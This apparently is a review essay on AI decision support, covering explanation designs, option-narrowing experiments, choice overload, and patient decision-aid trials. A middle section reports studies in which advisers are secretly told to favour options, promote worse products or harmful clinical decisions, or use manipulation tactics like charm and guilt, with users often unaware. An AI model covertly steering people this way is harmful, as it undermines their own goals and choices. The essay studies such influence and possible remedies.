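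The experiment also shows, by accident, what happens when a user's goal differs from the one an assistant was built to serve. Reicherts and colleagues told participants to invest for a cautious 40-year-old over ten years, and built both assistants to advise on that basis. Some participants tried to profit from short-term news instead. They found the advice about spreading risk too general and ignored it. ExtendAI kept giving advice suited to the cautious 40-year-old even though it had these participants' written reasoning.

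Clinicians in a Norwegian hospital also wanted to compare the software's prediction with their own judgment. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a team developing a system that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Technical explanations of the model did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of its prediction did, because they could check it against what they had seen. The team was allowed to show them the prediction only after they had decided on further treatment, and the test covered nine babies. The study is therefore evidence about what makes clinicians trust a system, but not about whether the system improves their decisions.

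### Arguments that users can edit

Evaluative AI as Miller described it has no fixed method for combining evidence. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. In the paper's example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. Each argument and each link starts with a weight between 0 and 1. A formula then raises an argument's strength if its supporters are strong and lowers it if its attackers are. When every argument starts at 0.5 and every link at 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31.

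Yin and colleagues list principles that such a ranking should satisfy. Adding evidence for an option should never lower its rank, and options with identical evidence should rank equally. Several existing formulas meet these conditions, but Yin and colleagues don't know whether any existing formula also prevents a small change in the weights from reversing the ranking, as one did in the knee surgery example.

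This approach suits people with different goals mainly because users can contest the result by changing a weight or adding their own argument. Dave X, who put off his knee operations because his wife needed him at home, could add "I can't be laid up for six weeks" as an attack on having surgery now, and give it a high weight. The ranking would then change only for him. Yin and colleagues' example contains only medical arguments, and they define the ranking as one of plausibility, so a designer would have to allow for personal reasons like his.

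A ranking may also make people fixate on the top option, which is part of the problem that evaluative AI was meant to solve. Miller warned in 2023 that showing the probability of each option might have this effect, just as a recommendation does. The proposal is a position paper and includes no user test. Over a third of Kornowicz's evaluative AI group did not open the evidence every time, so it would be optimistic to expect most people to edit a network of arguments.

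### Letting an AI remove actions

A system can also narrow the options and leave the final choice to the person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a wildfire-fighting game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and on each turn the player puts out the fire on one burning tile while fire may spread from the others. The player's score is the number of tiles still healthy when the fire dies out.

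An AI agent, trained on the game, scores every burning tile according to how useful it would be to put out. The program rescales these scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player may then choose any tile *a* for which

*q*(*a*) + *W* ≥ *q*(best) − ε,

where *q* is the rescaled score, *W* is a small random boost, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much choice the player has. Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0. Ignoring the boost, an ε of 0.1 leaves the player the top two and an ε of 0.3 leaves three. At 1 the player can choose any tile, and at 0 only the agent's favourite is left. The other tiles appear faded, and the player can't select them.

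Without the boost, raising ε just past 0.2 would suddenly add the third tile, and players' results might jump. The boost instead makes the third tile only slightly more likely to appear when ε rises slightly. Straitouri and colleagues prove that players' average results must then change smoothly with ε, so games played at one setting also provide information about nearby settings.

This lets them search for the best setting with a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which a gambler has to try repeatedly to find out which pays best. Here each value of ε is a machine and each game is one pull of the lever. The algorithm works as follows:

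1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play a few games with ε at the midpoint of each.
2. Drop any interval whose average result is too far below the best one to be likely to contain the best setting.
3. Cut the remaining intervals in half and play more games at each new midpoint (in the experiment's version, four times as many as in the round before).
4. Repeat until the budget of games runs out, then use the midpoint with the best average.

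Altogether, 1,600 people played 16,000 games at many settings of ε. The best setting was around 0.1, where players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing with no restrictions. The reward counts the tiles that catch fire, so they lost roughly 30% less forest. They also did 2.31% better than the agent playing alone, although the agent was far better than unaided people. In tests on the recorded games, the bandit algorithm found the best setting more efficiently than spreading the same number of games evenly over the whole range.

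The gain over the agent is small but important, because in many other experiments people working with an AI have done worse than the AI alone. A likely reason for the gain is that the agent is good at ruling out bad moves, while people can sometimes choose better than the agent among moves it rates almost equally. Players also didn't need to judge when to trust the agent, because the system settled that for them by fading out tiles.

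The same feature makes the method risky when people have different goals. A player might care most about a cabin in one corner of the forest. The agent has learned to save as many tiles as possible, so it may give the burning tile beside the cabin a score of only 0.8. With ε at 0.1, the player then cannot select that tile. They could ignore a recommendation they disagreed with, but they cannot take an action the system has removed. The bandit algorithm would not correct this, because it looks for the setting with the best average score for the forest. A designer could instead score each action separately for every likely goal, and keep any action that comes close to the best for at least one of them. Straitouri and colleagues did not test this, though they say that high-stakes uses would need to take safety and fairness into account.

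### How much restriction people notice

The wildfire experiment measured how well people played but not how they felt about losing options. Faas, Bergs and colleagues measured both in *Give Me a Choice* (2024). Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and had seven seconds to choose what it should do. Everyone saw six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on the group, they could select all six, or the AI greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and participants could always select it.

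Participants with only one selectable action had little chance of making a mistake, so they were faster and more accurate than the rest. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six actions did. After the first video, the groups with a choice rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than the group without one. After the fifth, the difference was 0.7 to 1.0 points, so a test lasting only a few minutes would have missed most of it.

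Faas and colleagues found a clear drop in felt autonomy only when participants had a single action left. Participants did not seem to notice the difference between having two actions and having six. Among those who had some choice, the ones who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. This is a correlation, and success may have made them feel more in control, since they learned after every video whether they had saved the drone.

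This suggests that a system can remove four out of six actions without making people feel much less free. It also means that asking users whether they feel free is a poor test of whether they still have the options they need. In this experiment, the removed actions were all wrong and stayed visible in grey. But if a system left out the treatment a patient would have wanted without telling her, she might feel just as free as these participants did with two actions.

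### Choice overload

The opposite worry is that people get too many options. In a 2000 experiment, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or six. Of the customers who stopped at the table, 3% bought a jam when there were 24, compared with 30% when there were six. Psychologists call it choice overload when a larger selection makes people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they chose. If this effect were general, it would be a simpler reason for short menus than the formula for the best menu size.

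Offering more options does not generally cause choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 people and found an average effect of almost zero. Some experiments found strong overload, while others found that people did better with more options, especially people who already knew what they liked. Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify conditions that reliably produced overload.

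Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found that overload is more likely when the decision is difficult, when the options are complex to compare, when people are unsure what they want, and when they mainly want to finish with little effort. Once they took these factors into account, the overall effect of a larger selection was significant. This is compatible with an average effect of zero, which can result from harm in some situations and benefit in others.

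Many patients facing a preference-sensitive decision meet most of these conditions. The treatments differ in kind, the decision is hard, and the patient may never have thought about how much she fears an operation. Her list of options still need not be short, because a better comparison between them, or help working out what she wants, would address the same causes. People who feel uninformed may also want more choice. The encyclopaedia entry *Choice overload* describes research by Hadar and Sood that suggests offering more options for products people feel they know little about, such as wine, and fewer for those they feel they know well, such as soft drinks.

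Another problem is that a common test for overload can miss it. The test compares how often people choose nothing from a small selection and from a large one. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) points out that if people chose well, far fewer should choose nothing from the large selection, because more of them should find something they like. Suppose each customer has a 10% chance of liking any given jam enough to buy it, independently of the others. With six jams, 53% of customers find nothing they like. With 24 jams, only 8% do. If 53% buy nothing in both cases, the usual test detects no overload, even though nearly half of the customers offered 24 jams left without one they would have liked.

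Existing studies may therefore underestimate overload, by an amount that depends on how much people's tastes differ. If everybody's favourite jam is strawberry, a table of six that includes strawberry already suits them all, and adding 18 jams should make no difference. If tastes vary widely, the larger selection should benefit people much more, so if the rate of buying stays the same, overload has offset a larger benefit.

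### Tasks with one right answer

Apart from the studies of choice overload, nearly all these experiments gave everyone the same goal. Each stranger's income was either above the median or below it, each theme was either there or not, and one action saved the drone. The wildfire game had no single right move, but every player earned the same points for the same tiles. Researchers have good reason to design experiments this way, since they can't count mistakes without defining them. But in these tasks, any method that steers people towards the correct answer counts as an improvement, and removing the other answers does no harm.

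When people's goals differ, results like these can hide the fact that some people choose worse with help. As an invented example, suppose option A is best for 90 people in 100 and option B is best for the other ten, and that 80% of each group choose correctly without help. Software that recommends A to everyone might raise that figure to 95% in the larger group and cut it to 50% in the smaller one. Overall, correct choices would still rise from 80 to about 90 in 100. An experiment that treated A as the right answer for everyone would show an even larger improvement, because it would count every person persuaded to switch from B to A as a success.

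Treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, comes closer to a decision without one right answer. Guidelines leave doctors considerable discretion over how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how 25 physicians treated difficult sepsis cases. They gave the physicians eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan, and asked them to think aloud. Different kinds of information had different effects, such as helping the physicians resolve a contradiction in the case or making them consider an alternative. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on decisions where practice varies and doctors have discretion. Even here, though, the doctors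 all wanted to keep the patient alive and disagreed mainly about how to do it.

To test whether a design serves people with different goals, researchers would have to ask participants about their goals before showing them anything, randomly assign them to different designs, and score each person's choice against that person's own goal. They would also need to report results separately for people with unusual goals, because an average would mostly reflect the majority. Reicherts and colleagues could have done this in their investment study by letting people invest for themselves, but they assigned an investor profile so that people would not just buy their usual funds without much thought.

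## Experiments with advisers that favour one option

An adviser has a lean if it tends to favour one of several defensible options. An adviser that always argues for the same option can change what people choose without being wrong. Accuracy scores can't detect this effect, because none of these options counts as a mistake. Researchers can measure it by randomly assigning people to advisers that lean in opposite directions and comparing their choices.

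### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of this kind from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers recruited 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Participants had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

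Before the recommendation came four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All member farms |
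| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |

(Levels adjustment compares the farms' results after allowing for other differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group of farms changed over time.)

Choices like these can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the advice raised yields by 6% on small farms and 1% on large ones, four farms in five are small, and the large farms grow 80% of the crop. The average gain is 5% if every farm counts equally, and the programme passes, but it is 2% if farms are weighted by production, and the programme fails. Equal weights suit a cooperative that wants to help as many members as possible, while production weights suit one that wants the largest harvest.

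For each of the four decisions, and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know that their agent had been assigned an option to favour.

The analysts chose the option their agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Equivalently, they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The 72 points are the better measure of influence. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way either way it landed. Half of that 28% matched the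 agent's preferred option by luck, which brings the total to 86%.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent then contradicted them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. According to 凤凰网, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence.

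The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). Each participant made only one recommendation, so the trial was less able to detect an effect, and by then participants had their own estimate to go on, though that estimate depended on the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So an adviser can influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it, even if it has little direct effect on the last step.

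Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register plans in advance so that they can't pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The delay hardly weakens the 72-point effect, which is too large for a favourable choice of analysis to explain, but it is a reason for more caution about borderline results such as the 17-point one. There is also reason for caution about the 82% figure, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of only 50 people.

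The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistics but not the subject. Wright (2026) suggests in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that experienced farmers might have followed the agent less. The researchers had told the agent to favour one side, an instruction ordinary users rarely give.

Agents have leanings even without such instructions. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned leaning, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers described in different ways. In all three subject areas tested, agents concluded that there was an effect most often when the description fitted what they already believed.

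A shared default could do more harm than the random leans in the trial. The coin flips pushed analysts in different directions, so a reader comparing their reports could have noticed the disagreement and seen that the answer depended on the method. If the same model pushes every team in the same direction, their reports will agree, and readers may mistake this for independent confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this in science and policy, including AI safety research.

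Even so, analysts would lose a lot by working without the agent. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips decided which way an agent leaned, not who had one, so they don't strengthen this comparison. But a gap this large suggests that the agent greatly improved the parts of the work that have right answers, while its lean settled most of the choices with no right answer.

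### Advisers told to promote a worse option

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied advisers whose hidden objective was against the user's interests. PNAS published the experiment in September 2026. Its 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a fight with a close friend). Each situation had one best option and three worse ones. The worse products included one that did not exist, one that exceeded the buyer's needs and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The worse ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

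Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One group had a neutral adviser. Another had an adviser with secret instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up with a particular worse option, 50 for any other worse option and nothing for the best one. A further group's adviser had the same instructions plus a set of manipulation tactics, such as charm and guilt.

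Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives the published results, in which the two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. (The probability rises by a smaller factor. If 20% of people would have preferred a worse option anyway, multiplying the odds by eight raises the figure to 67%.) The probability of preferring a worse option rose by as much as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The hidden objective also removed the benefit of good advice. In the 2025 version's analysis, participants switched to the best option in 31.7% of financial cases after talking to the neutral adviser, but in only about 5% after talking to either misaligned one.

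The manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made the adviser's hidden objective easier to notice. In the financial situations, 28.9% of people whose adviser used the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden objective. Most participants in both groups still found their adviser helpful (78.9% and 86.8% respectively, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser).

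Unlike in Anthropic's trial, one option in this experiment was better by design. The researchers could therefore measure harm, and a suspicious participant could in principle have found something wrong, such as a product that did not exist, whereas the analysts in Anthropic's trial had nothing false to find. Checking facts and testing an adviser for hidden objectives would help against the advisers in the PNAS experiment, but a true, one-sided argument for a defensible option would pass both checks. Sabour and colleagues also measured stated preferences about imaginary situations, while the analysts made decisions in a realistic piece of work.

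Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, studied 225 physicians who treat patients with critical brain injuries and illnesses. Each worked through real, anonymised cases with the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones. The rate of harmful decisions was 2% with the helpful version and 49% with the harmful version, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

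### Changing a decision without gaining trust

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured people's trust in an AI adviser separately from their decisions, which bears on whether designers can detect undue influence by monitoring trust. In the September 2026 experiment, 240 people ranked three anonymised drug-company shares, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The data came from real companies, and each share came with a case for and against buying it. Participants' first rankings covered all six possible orders, which suggests that none was obviously right. The AI argued for one of these orders, which the researchers had assigned in advance regardless of the participant's views.

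The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently. One adapted the AI's way of talking to the participant's personality. The other fitted the framing of the AI's arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, without changing the evidence or the recommended ranking. Adapting to personality had no reliable effect on participants' rankings. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

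Yet participants who got tailored arguments did not rate the AI detectably higher on any of seven measures, including trust, intelligence and correctness. Those who began further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it but judged its advice less correct. Part of this difference in movement arises because someone who already agrees with the ranking cannot move closer to it. Still, the result shows that people can shift towards advice they rate poorly.

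In this experiment, the AI tailored its advice to promote the ranking it had been assigned, rather than to serve people's different goals. It could connect a person's values to any of the six rankings, so an argument that mentioned those values was no evidence that the ranking suited them. A useful test of a personalised adviser is whether its recommendation changes when the person's goals change.

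Trust can also rise without any change in decisions. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. This may be because people have firmer views about giving money away than about how to weight farms in a dataset. Some conversations may also have raised donations while others lowered them, which a comparison of groups would not show. Either way, a designer can't infer an adviser's effect on decisions from people's ratings of it.

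### Persuasion, saving effort or reasonable deference

The agent may have persuaded the analysts. It made a substantive case for its option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. This is only limited evidence of persuasion, because analysts who had simply gone along with the agent would also have needed a justification and could have used the one it had just given them. The effect of tailored arguments on share rankings also suggests persuasion. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds further support, reporting that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

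Others may have been saving effort, since participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the output, so they completed less of it.

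Deferring can also be reasonable. Suppose an analyst thinks that her own first impression is right 60% of the time and that the agent is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the agent is right is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%,

so she should switch. The participants were new to farming, and the agent seems to have made few serious mistakes, so many of them could have reasoned this way. Their error would have been to assume that the agent's preference contained information, when in fact a coin had set it.

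This calculation applies only to questions with a right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes choices that depend instead on the experience and values of the person making them. An agent's skill at statistics gives it no authority on whether a small farm should count as much as a large one, and a medical chatbot's accuracy about infection rates gives it no authority on whether the risk is worth taking.

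Each explanation suggests a different design. If people are persuaded by one-sided arguments, the adviser should make the best case for each option. If they are saving effort, they may skip any extra arguments, and it would be better to point out the one or two decisions that could reverse the result. If they are deferring to the adviser because they think it is competent, it should recommend an answer on factual questions, say plainly when it has no good basis for preferring one option, and leave questions of value to the user.

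Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were convinced or merely went along. Participants may have been persuaded, saved effort, or deferred to the agent because they thought it knew better, and all three can be true of the same person. A further experiment could separate these explanations. If persuasion is the main cause, adding the opposing arguments should reduce the agent's influence. If people are saving effort, giving them more to lose from a careless choice should reduce it. Telling participants that the agent's preference is arbitrary should matter most to those who defer.

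### Why feeling in charge is poor evidence

More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their justifications. Wright reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

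The 15% figure alone does not prove that the rest were unaware of the agent's influence. The researchers had asked for justifications, and "the agent suggested it" doesn't justify a statistical method. People can also make a view their own after someone argues them into it. But many of these analysts would probably have felt the same ownership of the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way.

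The analysts could not have discovered this by introspection. If a person is in charge of a decision, the outcome should change when her goals change, and stay the same when only the adviser's lean changes. To check the second condition, an analyst would need to know what she would have chosen with an adviser that leaned the other way, but each analyst worked with only one version of the agent. She could see that she had approved every step herself, but that is compatible with the coin having determined most of them.

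Experience may not make people's accounts of their own decisions more reliable. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of houses before asking people to value them. The prices influenced estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

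Participants who got tailored arguments about shares reported feeling more influenced than those who did not, but they still moved towards the AI's ranking, so noticing the influence did not cancel it. If a company asks its users whether they felt in control, it will therefore miss some influence that they didn't notice, and it will learn little about whether those who did notice could resist it.

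### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They also suggest making decision points visible during the work and encouraging experts to state their assumptions. They argue that organisations should decide which choices need independent judgement and set aside time for them. The trial did not test these remedies, since all 50 participants had an agent that favoured one option.

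Other results suggest how well it would work to ask people for their own view first. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted them, and about 7% of the time when it agreed. Averaging the two cases, they ended up with the agent's option about three-quarters of the time, compared with 86% for all decisions. Forming a view first may have helped a little, although people who take a side early probably hold it more firmly anyway. In the experiments on shares and on hidden objectives, everyone recorded a view before meeting the AI, and many still changed it. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step, so we don't know whether it made people less likely to change their view. Recording a view does at least let a person see afterwards that it changed and ask why. But if the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell people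 what they want to hear, asking first might just lead it to agree with a hasty answer.

The evidence for arguing both sides is also incomplete. Experiments with evaluative AI on tasks with a right answer had conflicting results. Rahman and colleagues gave every participant the case for and against each share, and an AI that argued for one ranking still moved people towards it. This suggests that balanced background material isn't enough to offset a one-sided conversation. An adviser that argues both sides in the conversation might do better, but this needs testing on decisions where both options are defensible.

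Disclosure alone looks weak, because people's choices shifted even when they felt influenced. Rahman and colleagues propose showing users the AI's goals and what personal information it is using, and letting them control the personalisation. Friction, such as a pause before accepting a suggestion, has slightly more support. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, mentions work shared by Renee Gosline in which well-placed friction improved outcomes with little loss of efficiency. When the options are all defensible, though, researchers would first have to define an improved outcome by the person's own goals.

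Another remedy for data analysts is to run the analysis both ways. Before Turner puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain how his conclusions would change under alternative choices. Four decisions with two options each make only 16 combinations, and an agent could run them all quickly. If 15 support rolling out the programme, the board can mostly ignore the method. If the answer depends entirely on how to weight small farms, the board can see that it needs to settle that question itself. A chatbot could similarly show a patient which of her priorities would change its recommendation, although she can't both have the operation and go without it to compare the results.

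Researchers could test any of these remedies with the method that revealed the problem. They would randomly choose which option the adviser favours, add the remedy for half of the participants, and measure how much the 72-point gap shrinks. They would also need to check that people still benefit from the adviser's help on questions of fact, because the gap would also disappear if everyone ignored the adviser.

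## Trials of decision aids in medicine

Patients have to live with the treatments they choose, unlike most people in the experiments so far. Medical researchers have been testing ways to help them choose since at least 1995. Most of these trials test patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites about one choice, such as whether to have a knee replaced. Patients use them alongside a conversation with a doctor. Few of the aids contain AI, but they are designed for preference-sensitive decisions, and the trials can show whether patients get the treatments they want.

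### What a decision aid contains

The largest body of evidence comes from Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* that an aid should at least state the decision, give evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients clarify how much each benefit and harm matters to them.

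The quality criteria in *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* are more specific. An aid should describe what happens if the patient does nothing, say how often each outcome occurs and in what group of patients, and use the same time period and denominator for every option where it can. The Versus Arthritis knee leaflet would score lower on these criteria because it gives no figures for clots and infections.

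Values clarification is the part of an aid that helps patients work out what matters to them and which option fits. Ayre, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Values Clarification and Health-Literate Design in Patient Decision Aids*, describe an exercise for people with sciatica, a pain in the leg that a damaged disc in the spine can cause. Surgery probably relieves the pain sooner but makes no difference in the long run, so the choice depends largely on how hard the patient finds it to wait. The exercise works as follows:

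1. The patient moves a slider for each consideration. For pain, one end says that it is manageable, which favours trying other options first, and the other says that it is not, which favours surgery.
2. After each answer, a bar chart re-sorts itself to put the patient's strongest reasons at the top.
3. If the answers favour one option overall, the name of that option darkens.
4. The patient can reword any slider and add reasons of their own.
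5. The patient picks an option, and the aid shows whether it fits their answers.

Ayre and colleagues cite evidence that the most common exercises in decision aids, such as listing pros and cons or rating the importance of each reason, do not lead people to choices that fit their values. Confluence Health's knee aid relies on such ratings. Telling people directly whether their choice fits their values may work better.

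A mismatch doesn't prove that the patient chose badly, because the sliders may have left out the deciding reason. The designers' choice of sliders also affects the result. Four sliders about pain and one about surgical risk would point most patients towards surgery, much as near-duplicate goals inflate the human power metric. Letting patients add their own reasons reduces this problem if they notice that something is missing.

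Ayre and colleagues showed the aid to 20 patients and 20 clinicians. One patient liked it because it made clear that "there isn't only one way to go about things". These interviews helped improve the design, but they can't show whether the exercise changes what people choose. Many other aids may be too hard for the people who most need them to read. Ayre and colleagues cite a review in which only 12% of 213 trials addressed the needs of people with low health literacy or from disadvantaged groups.

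### What 209 trials found

The Cochrane review covers 209 trials, 107,698 people and 71 different decisions. It compares decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, from 0 to 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 |
| Informed choice that matched the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 |
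| Clinician made the decision | 0.72 times as many people | 21 |
| Later regret, from 0 to 100 | No clear difference | 22 |

The third result is the closest to informed choice. Sonoda and Uppugunduri (2024), in *Decision Aids for Patients Facing Health Treatment or Screening Decisions*, convert it to a rise of 18.6 percentage points, or one extra person for about every six who use an aid. Together with the ratio of 1.75, this implies that the share of people who made an informed choice that matched their values rose from about 25% to about 43%. By this measure, more than half of those who used an aid still did not make such a choice.

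Most of the 21 trials used a questionnaire that combines measures of what people know, want and do. A woman who doesn't want a screening test and doesn't have one has acted on her values, but she counts as making an informed choice only if she also knows enough about the test. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people learning more without choosing differently. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* expresses only moderate confidence in the result because just one trial in ten measured it. That is a low share for an intervention meant to help people choose according to their values.

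### Which treatments people chose less often

The 2017 edition of the Cochrane review found that decision aids made people 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, though this result was on the borderline of statistical significance. They also made men 12% less likely to choose the PSA blood test for prostate cancer.

Other analyses make both effects less certain. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* (2019) pooled 19 trials and found no significant effect on whether men were screened. For cancer screening more broadly, *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that aids improved knowledge but did not clearly change uptake. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 sets of results from 9,938 patients and found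 that those with an aid chose the more invasive treatment 0.97 times as often as those without one, which is no clear difference.

An average near 1 could still hide effects in opposite directions for different operations:

| Operation | Chosen with an aid, relative to without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-back surgery | 0.70 | 0.49 to 1.01 |
| Permanent heart pump | 0.77 | 0.51 to 1.15 |
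| Hip or knee replacement | 1.01 | 0.89 to 1.15 |
| Preventive removal of breasts, ovaries or womb | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.24 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the operation. That is plausible, but their test for differences between operations was not significant (*p* = 0.08), and the first two rows are each based on two trials.

Even a clear fall in surgery rates would not show whether a decision aid had helped. If patients had overestimated what back surgery could do for them, a good aid would correct the mistake and fewer would want the operation. But a leaflet that dwelt on complications could reduce surgery by the same amount. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to know what each patient wanted and which treatment they got.

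### An AI-enabled aid for knee arthritis

Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) collected this information in a randomised trial in Austin, Texas, reported in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*. All the patients had advanced arthritis and were candidates for a knee replacement. The control group of 100 received education about the condition, the treatments and their risks, with a four-question quiz. The other 101 received the same education and two further components.

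The first covered preferences. Patients rated how much lasting pain relief they wanted, how ready they were to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. Each scale ran from surgery at one end to no surgery at the other. Patients also answered three questions about whether they knew enough about the risks and benefits, knew what mattered most to them, and felt able to make the right decision.

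The second part used a machine-learning model to estimate that patient's chances of a worthwhile improvement and of a serious complication after surgery. The model was trained on more than 700,000 people who had had a knee replaced, and it used details such as age, weight, other illnesses and current knee function. Given one patient who went on to benefit and one who did not, it would rate the first as more likely to benefit about 77% of the time. The equivalent figure for complications was 72%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the predictions are informative but will often be wrong about an individual.

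Patients and surgeons reviewed the resulting report before they met. The main results were:

| Outcome | Full aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality, from 0 to 100 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Treatment concordance | 91% | 76% |
| Had a knee replacement | 25% | 15% |
| Regret after 6–9 months, from 0 to 100 | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Knee health after 6–9 months, from 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 47.0 |

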